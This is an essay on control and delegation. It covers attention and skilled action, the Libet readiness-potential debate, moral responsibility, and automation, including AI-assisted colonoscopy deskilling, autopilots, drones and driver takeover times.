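Paying attention to an action does not always improve control over it, and can make experts perform worse. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which 21 experienced golfers putted towards a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. In one condition, they had to attend to their swing and say "stop" when the club finished its follow-through. In another, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. The ball stopped an average of 19.44 centimetres from the target when they attended to the swing and 13.74 centimetres when they listened for the tone, compared with 15.09 centimetres in ordinary practice putts beforehand. Attending to the swing clearly made the golfers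 worse, while listening for the tone did not reliably improve on practice.

Beilock and colleagues then asked ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, to dribble a ball through a row of cones with one foot at a time. The players either kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball or listened for a word on a tape. The average times, in seconds, were:

| Players | Foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
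|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced | Left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice | Right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice | Left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attention slowed the experienced players' right feet but helped their left feet, and it helped the novices with both. The practice runs always came first, so some of the improvement over them may be due to learning. The last two columns give a better comparison, because Beilock and colleagues varied the order of those conditions. Attention had opposite effects on an experienced player's two feet on the same course, so whether it improves someone's control depends on how well she has mastered the movement.

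Performance also depends on what people attend to. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, again found that expert golfers putted least accurately when they attended to the swing. But in *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007), highly skilled batters did best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat. They were still attending to their action, but to its effect rather than their hand movements.

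Some psychologists use results like these to explain choking, or performing worse under pressure. They think pressure makes a player self-conscious, so she attends to movements that are normally automatic and disrupts them. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, describe a 2004 experiment by Rob Gray that seems to fit this view. Gray offered expert batters a $20 reward for improving in a batting simulation. Under this pressure they batted worse, but they got better at reporting whether the bat was moving up or down.

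Christensen and colleagues doubt that the experiments support such a general theory. The usual distractions, such as listening for tones, have no emotional significance, so they tell us little about a player distracted by fear of embarrassing failure. Interviews and other qualitative studies of choking have produced results that conflict with the theory. The laboratory tasks also differ greatly from real competition. One might add that a golfer has no use for the exact moment at which her club stops. Making her announce it shows that attention to an unhelpful detail can spoil a putt, but not that every kind of attention does.

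### Strategy above, movement below

Christensen and colleagues hold that skilled performance in sport combines conscious and automatic control. An expert mostly leaves the details of a movement to well-practised processes and uses her attention for strategy, such as where to place the ball, what her opponent is planning and how to adapt to the wind. They therefore think automatic processes alone could hardly sustain expertise in a changing environment. A tennis player who had automated everything, for example, would be helpless against an opponent with an unfamiliar style.

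The division between strategy and movement is not rigid. Christensen and colleagues say that experts can shift their attention very quickly between levels and make small adjustments even to the fine details of a movement. In *They've Lost Control* (2014), the philosopher Ellen Fridland adds a level between strategic control and the fine control of movement, a trained form of attention that picks out what matters without the expert having to decide where to look. An experienced driver's eyes go to a ball rolling into the road before she has told herself that a child may follow it. Fridland counts this as control by the driver, because the driver's training and goals have shaped what her attention selects.

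Wayne Wu, another philosopher of action, suggests classifying the features of an action, rather than whole actions, as controlled or automatic. A feature is controlled if the agent's intention specifies it, and automatic otherwise. When someone reaches for a glass of water, she intends to pick up that glass, so her choice of the glass is controlled. She has no intention about how far apart to hold her fingers, so that feature is automatic. On this definition, almost every action is partly controlled and partly automatic. A drawback is that this sense of "controlled" is narrower than the ordinary one, since most people would say that a pianist controls the curve of her fingers even when she has no plan for it.

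Wu's distinction helps show that, contrary to the ideal of direct control, people consciously choose mostly their goals and strategies and rely on practice for the details of the movement.

### When the decision happens

Even conscious choices might come too late to control our actions. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before voluntary movements.

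For unplanned movements, the build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet and colleagues found the same order even in series where participants said that all 40 of their movements had been spontaneous. They concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it. Libet thought that people could still consciously veto the movement in the remaining time, which would let them consciously stop an action but not start one.

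In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the build-up. Their model treats it as the sum of small random changes in brain activity. In each short step of time Δt, the level of activity *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to take part. The leak *kx* pulls the activity *x* back down, *ξ* is random noise, and *c* sets its size. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. The push alone is too weak to raise *x* that far, so *x* hovers below the threshold until a chance run of upward noise carries it over.

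Researchers usually find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. This selects stretches of activity that end at the threshold, so the average has to show a rise. Similarly, a town that looked only at the hours before each flood would always see the river rising, although most rises lead to no flood. On Schurger's account, the decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, much later than the start of the readiness potential.

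*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Schurger and colleagues tested a prediction of the model. Participants pressed a button at will, but sometimes a sound signaled them to press it at once. If brain activity rises and falls by chance, people should respond fastest when the sound comes near a peak. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that began well before the sound, which participants could not have predicted.

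Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later made the noise more realistic by letting each random change depend on earlier ones, as happens in nerve tissue. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

Neither outcome does much to support the ideal of direct control. If Libet was right about human action in general, nobody begins an action consciously, and machines would fail to meet the ideal because they lack something that people lack too. If Schurger is right, the experiment shows neither that the brain decides first nor that people consciously guide their movements from moment to moment. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* sets out an interpretation in which random activity biases when a person consciously decides to move.

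Participants in the experiments have no reason to move now rather than two seconds later, so the timing may as well be left to chance. They have already decided, consciously and for a reason, to do what the experimenter asked. A driver entering a bend has a reason to turn the wheel at a particular moment, so findings about arbitrary timing don't automatically apply to her.

### Influences people do not notice

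Some psychologists have claimed that automatic behaviour follows cues unrelated to a person's reasons. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to arrange scrambled words into sentences. Half of the students got some words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". The researchers then secretly timed the students walking down a corridor a little under ten metres long. Those who had seen the words about old age took about 8.3 seconds, and the others about 7.3. This is an example of priming, in which something a person has just encountered affects her later behaviour without her noticing.

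Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 participants, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a person with a stopwatch. They found no difference in walking speed. In another experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The words about old age slowed participants only when the experimenter expected slow walking. The experimenters may have given participants hints without realising it, and this may also explain the original result.

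Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio cite Bargh's work to support their reply that people often don't know what makes them act. They knew about the controversy over replication, and they say in a footnote that this part of their case holds if the priming research is sound. They add that little in their argument depends on it. That seems right, because their reply is modest and the letter-search experiments support it better than the walking study does.

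In *Control: Conscious and Otherwise* (2009), Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland deny that human control is frail just because small, unnoticed features of a situation can influence people. They argue that unconscious processes can themselves exercise control, by keeping behaviour directed at a goal and holding distractions in check. A woman talking to a friend in a crowded street, for example, may avoid other people, step over a kerb and ignore the shop windows without attending to any of it. A sound priming result would have been awkward for this view, because someone who slows down because she has read the word "bingo" is responding to something irrelevant, which looks more like a loss of control than unconscious control. The failed replication helps their case by removing one well-known example of a trivial cue taking over someone's behaviour.

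### Awareness of what matters morally

Even if unconscious processes can control movement, they may not be enough for responsibility. Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that make it right or wrong. He thinks consciousness makes information available to the whole mind, including a person's values and plans. Without consciousness, information about what a person is doing can trigger a practised routine, but the person can't check it against everything else they care about.

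Levy uses the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to the home of his wife's parents, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. Parks had enough control over his movements to steer a car through several miles of streets, but Levy holds that he was not responsible, because he was unaware that he was attacking people he had every reason not to hurt.

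Levy's condition for responsibility is much weaker than the ideal's requirement of attention. A driver doesn't have to attend to her hands on the wheel to be responsible for where she steers. She does need to know that there is a cyclist beside her, but she doesn't have to think about the cyclist at every moment, as long as the knowledge guides what she does and comes to mind easily when she needs it.

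George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), thinks that even this requirement is too strong. He imagines a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A quarrel there makes her forget the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Many people would blame her even though she was unaware that the dog was in danger. Levy would excuse her unless she had knowingly taken a risk at some earlier moment. He and Sher disagree about whether failing to notice something can itself be a fault. On both views, though, whether she is to blame does not depend on how conscious she was of her movements in the playground.

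### What follows for machines

Of the five parts of direct and conscious control, attention is the one ordinary action most clearly lacks. Choice is also only partly present, since a walker chooses where to go and when to stop, but rarely how to place each foot.

A person usually has feedback and can correct her movements, but she often does so without awareness. In an experiment that Melvyn Goodale and colleagues published in 1986, people reached for a light that jumped to a new position while their eyes were moving towards it. They adjusted their reach in mid-movement without noticing the jump. Joshua Shepherd's account of control in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) fits such cases. He holds that an agent has control to the extent that she can repeatedly do what she intends across a range of circumstances, adjusting to difficulties as they come up. Attention matters to this kind of control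 when it makes success more reliable, as it did when the footballers used their left feet. But a beginner at tennis can concentrate hard on the ball and her arm and still not control her shot.

Directness is harder to judge, because the processes that place a walker's foot may themselves count as a decision-maker. A defender of the ideal can reasonably answer that these processes are part of the walker, so nothing stands between her and her steps. On this view, delegating a task to one's own reflexes differs from delegating it to a machine, which is not part of its user. But directness then depends on whose process selects the movement, and no longer on whether anyone consciously guides it.

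Machines may still need attention even though people move their legs without thinking about it. People also drive when they are tired, and nobody treats that as a standard for self-driving cars. A software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, while one driver's habit endangers the people near her, so a regulator may reasonably demand closer supervision of the software than people give to their own movements. The regulator has to base that demand on the risk and on evidence that supervision reduces it.

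Human habits also have a safeguard that a machine may lack. When a walker stumbles, or the pavement turns to ice, her attention usually returns to her feet at once, and she starts to walk more carefully, like Ryle's mountaineer. Someone supervising a machine may not get such a clear signal, or may get it too late to act. And if Levy is right about responsibility, attention to morally important facts matters most. The person who sends out a delivery robot should know that its route passes a school at closing time, but she doesn't need to watch its wheels turn.

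## Delegating a task while keeping control of it

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think that someone who leaves a task to a machine can be in much the same position as a practised walker, who controls her steps without thinking about them. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Controlling is an activity, in which someone monitors and steers a thing. Control is a capacity, the standing ability to make the thing go as one wants.
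2. A person can be controlling something without having control of it, and can have control of it without doing any controlling.
3. Someone who delegates a task hands over the controlling, but she doesn't necessarily hand over the control.
4. This is true whether she delegates to her own reflexes or to a device, as long as she keeps overall control, which includes the power to change or end the delegation.
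5. So the lack of direct and conscious control over a machine is not in itself a reason to fear it.

### The guard and the office lights

A security guard watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe her as controlling without having control, though they admit that people may have different intuitions about the case. One could reply that she did control the entrance, which was all she was watching, and lacked control only over the floor of the vault. The example works better if the robbers play an old recording on her security screens, because she then watches over the vault as carefully as anyone could and still can't protect it.

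Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe the opposite case, the corridor outside their offices, where the lights come on when someone walks through the door. Nobody flips a switch or watches the lights. The two philosophers argue that the members of the department still control the lights and have only outsourced the work of turning them on and off.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio draw two claims from such cases. The weaker is that outsourcing the controlling need not reduce a person's control, and they say this is enough for their purposes. The stronger is that outsourcing may increase that control. People are lazy and forgetful about switches, so a department with automatic lights may control its energy use better than before.

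The stronger claim depends on what is being controlled. The same sensor gives the department more control over its electricity bill but gives a lecturer who wants to sit in the dark with a headache less control over the lamp above her. Anyone who says that a machine has increased or reduced human control therefore needs to say what the control is over, and much of the disagreement about automation may come from leaving this out.

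Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also think that delegation is a sign of competence. A tennis player stops looking at her racket once she is good enough to hit the ball without looking, so "more control, then, results in less controlling". This describes habits better than it describes machines. The people in the department did not get better at switching lamps before the sensor was installed. The competence is the sensor's, and a person can hand a machine a task that she never learned to do. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede in a footnote that organisations may also automate because of market pressure, whether or not the new system is more reliable, so buying a machine may not be a sign of competence in the way that leaving a task to habit usually is.

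### A car coasting downhill

Harry Frankfurt described a simpler case of control without interference in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A driver lets his car coast downhill and never adjusts its speed or direction because he is satisfied with both. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

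Both conditions are needed. Suppose the brakes and steering had failed at the top of the hill without the driver noticing. The car would take the same path, and he would be just as willing to act, but he would have no control over the car. A driver who had fallen asleep in a car with good brakes would have no control either. These drivers differ from Frankfurt's only in what would have happened if the car had drifted towards the verge.

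A defender of direct control can accept all this. Frankfurt's driver is awake and watching the road, so he is still monitoring the car, which is part of controlling it. Gravity makes no decisions, so no other decision-maker comes between him and the car. The example shows that control doesn't require constant interference, but the ideal of direct control never required interference for its own sake.

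Lane-keeping software is a hard case for the ideal of direct control because, unlike gravity, it makes decisions. It is an easier case under Frankfurt's conditions, since the driver keeps control as long as he is ready to overrule the software and can do so in time.

Nobody even watches the office lights. The department's members are prepared to intervene only in the sense that someone will complain if the corridor stays dark. Such a response would be slow and unreliable, but it is good enough for lighting a corridor.

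### A meeting or a switch

Suppose the department voted for automatic lights and could later vote to remove them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think this gives its members overall control, because they take part in a decision they can reverse. If university administrators had imposed the lights and the department had no influence, its members would have no control, however much they liked the result.

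Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the department can have real control over the lights without a switch that returns them to manual operation. They imagine a visitor with a reasonable complaint, perhaps that another system would save more energy. The members of the department couldn't fairly tell her that the matter was beyond their control just because the corridor has no switch. They would have to offer to raise it at the next meeting. In a footnote, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio admit that this intuition depends partly on the lights suiting everyone who uses them.

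Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are less confident about military drones. A political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones, and who still has access to the body that made the decision, may be responsible for what the drones do. But they think she may no longer count as controlling the drones if nobody can shut them down. She would then be like the drunk driver, who is responsible for hitting a pedestrian he can no longer avoid.

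Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't say exactly when a switch is necessary, and they suspect that the criteria for control vary with the context. Their two examples suggest that time matters most. If the corridor lights stay on all weekend, the department wastes some electricity, and a meeting on Monday is soon enough to deal with the fault. A drone that has picked the wrong target may fire within seconds, long before any committee could meet. The power to end a delegation gives people control over a harm only if they can use it before the harm happens, so even a switch may be too slow for the drone if nobody notices the mistake in time.

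A switch also has limits that a meeting doesn't. Shutting down a drone in flight may drop it on the people below, and an officer who can stop today's flight may have no say in whether another drone takes off tomorrow. For a dangerous machine, people probably need both a switch to stop a single flight and a meeting to decide the policy.

### When to take a task back

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend delegating everything. They give two conditions under which direct conscious control is preferable:

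- The routine that guides a person's behaviour may conflict with her wider goals. For example, a woman who drives to her office every weekday sets out on Saturday to visit her sister, and finds herself in the office car park.
- Someone else may take over a person's behaviour while she is not in conscious control, and turn it against her interests. A shopper on his usual round of the supermarket, for instance, may fill his basket with whatever the manager has placed at eye level.

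They suggest that the same conditions apply, with due caution, to military robots. A drone that destroys as many vehicles as it can may undermine its army's aim of winning over the local population, and an enemy may break into its software.

These conditions are a good guide to when delegation is risky, but they don't show that direct control is the best remedy. The woman visiting her sister could use a navigation system. The fear of hackers can even be a reason against direct control. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent needs a constant radio link, which an enemy may be able to jam or use. A drone that receives no signals after take-off is safe from this kind of attack, but nobody can switch it off. Its owners have to decide which danger is greater, and the ideal of direct control doesn't help them, because under that ideal, any loss of human steering counts as a loss of safety.

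### The night Kenneth Parks drove to his parents-in-law

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio discuss the harm that can follow from losing direct conscious control through the case of Kenneth Parks, the Canadian sleepwalker whom a jury acquitted of murder. In *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*, his lawyer, Edwardh (2004), describes how that night in May 1987 began. Parks fell asleep on the couch between one and two in the morning. Several hours later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket, and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. He then drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, mostly by motorway, a trip that usually took him ten to fifteen minutes.

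The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992), and in its judgment it described why the attack made so little sense. Parks had lost money on horse races, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. His parents-in-law knew about his troubles and supported him. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant", and the family had planned a supper for that day to discuss how he might put things right. Immediately after the attack he drove to a police station and said that he had killed two people, although his father-in-law survived.

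Five doctors gave evidence for the defence. All were sceptical at first but concluded that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. One doctor explained that in deep sleep the cortex, the part of the brain responsible for thought and voluntary movement, is in effect in a coma. Deeper structures that evolved earlier can still move the body and respond to what it meets. A lawyer asked whether Parks could have stopped what he was doing, and was told that he could not. The judges held that criminal law punishes only voluntary acts, and that on this evidence the jury had been right to consider sleepwalking rather than insanity.

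Parks's drive meets the first of the two conditions in an extreme form, since a routine ran its course against everything he cared about. It also resembles the case of the bank guard. Something in Parks was steering well enough to get a car along a motorway at night, but he could not make the car go where he wanted. The woman who ends up in the office car park is in a much better position, because she kept the capacity to intervene, which Parks had lost. She would have braked if a child had run into the road, and she turns round once she sees the car park. Lack of attention can't be what separates the two drivers, since neither was attending to the route.

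The case is less useful as a warning about delegation, because Parks never decided to leave the driving to his sleeping brain and had no reason to expect that he would drive in his sleep. His case shows how badly a routine can go wrong without overall control, but someone who knowingly delegates a task can arrange for that control beforehand.

The judges disagreed about what to do next. Chief Justice Lamer, with one colleague, wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace, which might have required Parks to report regularly to a sleep specialist. One doctor had called the risk of another violent episode infinitesimal. Lamer accepted this, but pointed out that the risk of the first killing had been infinitesimal too. The other six judges refused to send the case back. Justice Sopinka wrote that such an order needs probable grounds, not speculation, for expecting future misbehaviour.

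The treatment proposed for Parks was regular hours, enough sleep and no alcohol. Any control he could have over his sleepwalking had to be indirect and arranged in advance, because direct, conscious control is impossible during sleep, and nobody in the dispute proposed it.

### The control paradox

In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) applies the distinction between control and controlling to technology in general. People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, yet they fear that the same technology is taking control away from them. He calls this the control paradox. For example, someone with a thermostat controls the temperature of her house better than someone who feeds a stove, but she does much less to tend the fire.

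If control is a capacity, there is no contradiction, since the owner has given up an activity and gained a capacity. She may notice the loss first, because people can feel themselves doing something but can't feel an ability they aren't using. This would help explain why the fear of automation is so common even where automation works well. But a real loss of control would feel the same, so people can't tell from the feeling alone whether their fear is mistaken.

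Di Nucci applies the idea to drones, self-driving cars, medical algorithms and the video assistant referee in football. He also extends it to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives in order to be governed better, and then feel that the system neglects them. He argues that their lack of direct control could be one motive for populism, and that a better understanding of delegation might be part of the solution.

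Elections closely fit the 2014 account of overall control, since they are reversible decisions in which voters take part, but they also expose a weakness in that account. Each member of a ten-person department has a real chance of changing the decision about the lights, whereas one voter among forty million takes part in the same sense but has almost no chance of changing the result. Voters who say they have lost control may understand delegation perfectly well and be right about how little influence they have. Taking part in a reversible decision therefore counts as control only if a person's part is large enough to matter.

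Managers have long treated delegation as normal good practice. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a blog post from July 2026, objects to people calling the same practice irresponsible or immoral when the work goes to an AI agent. It argues that such delegation is "neither inherently wise nor inherently reckless". The 2014 chapter reaches a similar conclusion, but neither explains how a machine differs from the things people already delegate to. People still need to know this once they accept that delegation can be safe.

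### One's own body and someone else's machine

An obvious objection to the argument is that a machine is not like one's own body. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply that bodies also malfunction and that people are often ignorant of what moves them. They also question whether there is a principled line between body and machine. They mention Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sounds. It is difficult to say whether the antenna is part of his body or a device he uses.

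Some cases, such as Harbisson's, are hard to classify, but an army's drone isn't. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also suggest that machine faults may be easier to predict than bodily ones, because people designed the machine. This may be true of a light sensor, but it is much less plausible for the learning systems that worried Matthias.

The Parks case does support them on one point, since it shows that a process can be part of a person's body, as a walker's reflexes are, without being under that person's control. The processes that drove Parks's car were in his own brain, but he had no control over them.

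The judges in *R. v. Parks* also had to consider whether the cause of Parks's condition was internal or external, because an internal cause tends to count towards a verdict of insanity. The prosecution argued that an inherited tendency, lack of sleep, exercise and stress were all internal. Justice La Forest replied that a sleeping person can't use his conscious mind to resist ordinary strains, so one could compare their effect on him to that of a concussion on someone awake. He found the distinction between internal and external causes too blurred to be helpful. He was classifying a mental condition, not discussing machines, but his reasoning suggests that whether a cause lies inside or outside the body matters less than it seems to.

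Relying on a machine still differs from relying on a habit in two practical ways. First, a supplier can change the software of ten thousand machines overnight, and a hacker may be able to do the same, but nobody can change a walker's reflexes remotely. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio want direct control back partly because of the danger that an outsider will take over, so by their standards a connected machine needs more protection than a habit does. Second, a person practises a habit every time they rely on it but gets no practice when a machine does the task.

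### Who delegates and who keeps control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio usually write that "we" delegate a task and "we" keep overall control. The same people may do both in their department, but in many workplaces they don't. Suppose a company installs software that tells warehouse staff which shelf to go to next. The managers gain control over the flow of goods and can cancel the contract whenever they like. The staff used to plan their own routes, but now the software does that, and they have no vote on whether to use it.

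This limits the claim that delegation is a form of empowerment. It doesn't refute the 2014 argument, which is explicit that people with no part in the decision have no control. The software has empowered the managers, but someone who looks only at the company as a whole will miss what the staff have lost. The same applies in war, where a minister may approve a drone, an officer may launch it and a manufacturer may be the only one able to change its software. Each could sincerely say that one of the others has control.

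In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci comes close to this problem in a chapter on smartphones that distinguishes local from global control and mentions both empowerment and surveillance in its title. A phone lets its owner decide which road to take and whom to call. If the company behind the phone records all those choices, she may gain control over each small task but lose some control over who knows about her life.

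To apply the argument to a particular machine, one has to identify who had control before the machine arrived and who has it afterwards. It is reasonable to call the result delegation only if the two groups are the same or the first group agreed to the change. Otherwise, some people have lost control to others through the machine.

### Skills that fade without use

If control is a capacity, it matters whether the capacity lasts. A department can return to ordinary light switches at any time because everyone remembers how to use one, but pilots may lose the ability to fly an aircraft by hand.

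The writer Nicholas Carr made pilots his main example in *The Glass Cage* (2014). *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, recounts how the autopilot began as an aid for tired pilots and became the main controller of the aircraft. Decades of evidence suggest that pilots who mostly monitor the autopilot lose some of the physical and mental skills of flying. In February 2009, a turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when a stall warning came on and the autopilot disconnected. The captain should have pushed the control column forward, but he pulled it back. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

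Carr blames automation for weakening the skills that such pilots need. One crash is poor evidence for this, because pilots stalled aircraft long before they had good autopilots, and nobody can know what this captain would have done with more manual practice. The New Atlantis acknowledges that automation has also tended to make flying safer. Carr could still be right, because passengers may be safer overall even though each pilot has become less able to fly without help. In that case, the airline has more control than before and the pilot has less.

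A study of doctors in Poland measured performance directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. In late 2021, four centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, and the doctors could not choose when to use it.

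*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1,443 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after that, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

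| Examinations | Number | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower than before.

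The bottom row raises a problem for the claim that delegation increases control. Doctors using the software found adenomas no more often than they had on their own a few months earlier, before it arrived. Their rate was lower, though that difference could be due to chance. If we compare only the examinations after the software arrived, it seems to have helped, because doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it. Budzyń and colleagues note that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points in earlier randomised trials. They suggest that part of this gain may have come from doctors in the comparison group doing worse because they had grown used to having AI.

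The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't establish that the software caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that this extra workload might explain the result. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and for more than a third of them the reason for the examination was unknown.

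Some of the decline may be a statistical effect. The centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points, and unusually good months are often followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions.

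If the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue, when they discuss other possible causes, that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They suggest that people who regularly have AI support come to rely on it too much, and are then less motivated and less focused when they work alone. They cite as support an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they were using AI.

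On this explanation, the doctors still had the capacity to find adenomas but exercised it less. The distinction between control and controlling is useful here because losing a capacity and failing to exercise it need different remedies. A doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining, while one who has stopped looking hard may need only a shorter list of patients or a reminder that the software is off that day. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient in either case, so work that needs constant care requires people to exercise their capacity as well as have it.

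If people do lose a skill, their overall control weakens too. A hospital board may have every right to stop using its AI software, but if its doctors can no longer work well without it, stopping would mean worse care. The decision to use the software may then be irreversible in practice. The 2014 argument therefore needs a condition that isn't apparent from its example of the office lights, because no one forgets how to use a light switch. For a difficult task, keeping overall control includes keeping someone who can still do the task or having another system ready to take over.

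Not every lost skill matters in this way. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and few need to. How people delegate also matters. Carr contrasts early spell checkers, which marked a mistake and left the writer to correct it, with autocorrect, which changes the word before the writer notices the mistake. Writers could learn from the marks, but they learn nothing from autocorrect.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the worry from technical to moral skills in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She took the idea of deskilling from debates about factory work, where automation made the knowledge of machinists and other craft workers less valuable. Following Aristotle, she holds that practical wisdom depends on skills of moral judgement that people acquire through practice. If machines take over the situations in which people would have practised, they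 may never develop these skills. Her examples include automated weapons and social robots. A soldier who never has to decide whether to hold fire gets no practice in restraint, and a son who leaves his father's care to a robot may miss the experience that would have taught him patience.

Vallor describes what could happen, and nobody has measured moral skill the way doctors measure adenoma detection, which makes the danger harder to assess and to notice. A pilot can discover in a simulator that his flying has worsened, but someone whose moral judgement has worsened would have to use that same judgement to recognise it. She may also need it to decide whether a machine should keep doing the task. Vallor doesn't think the decline is inevitable. She argues that technology could also help people develop moral skills, but that market and cultural pressures currently favour their decline.

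## Supervising a machine and taking over in time

A person who can still do a task by hand helps in an emergency only if she can take over fast enough. Many cars now on sale, and many self-driving cars under test, depend on such a person to supervise their software and take direct control if needed. Frankfurt's two conditions for a driver coasting downhill imply that the supervisor has control only if she is prepared to intervene and can do so effectively.

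### From noticing to steady steering

Someone who takes over a car has to get through five steps, roughly in this order:

1. Notice: she sees the hazard or hears an alert.
2. Understand: she works out what the hazard is, where the other vehicles are and what the software is about to do.
3. Decide: she chooses whether to brake, steer or leave the matter to the software.
4. Act: she gets her hands and feet to the controls and uses them.
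5. Regain stable control: she settles into a steady line and speed.

A driver who is already steering by hand usually knows where the other cars are, and her hands are on the wheel. A supervisor may have to start from nothing. She prevents an accident only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ *T*

where *T* runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which braking or steering would still help.

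At 100 km/h a car covers about 69 metres in 2.5 seconds and 278 metres in 10. Suppose a lorry has broken down 150 metres ahead and the software has missed it. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 55 metres to stop, which leaves 95 metres, or 3.4 seconds, for the first four steps. A driver who completes them in 2.5 seconds stops about 26 metres short of the lorry, while one who takes 5 seconds hits it at almost 90 km/h.

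The fifth step takes much longer. In a simulator study that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built an equally dull test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one every second. Only 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, the pointer made a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

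Mackworth's observers had regular reminders of what they were looking for, because double steps came every two or three minutes on average. Someone supervising a good automatic system may go weeks without seeing a serious fault.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operators instead of solving them. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. The operator then has to watch for faults, which people do badly over long periods, and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice because the machine usually does the work.

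Bainbridge noticed two further difficulties. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault up to the controller's limit, so the operator learns of the fault only when it is serious. And companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, which leaves the operator poorly placed to judge when one of those decisions is wrong. Among other remedies, she suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Her examples came mainly from process plants, where operators sometimes have minutes to find out what is happening, while drivers seldom have that long.

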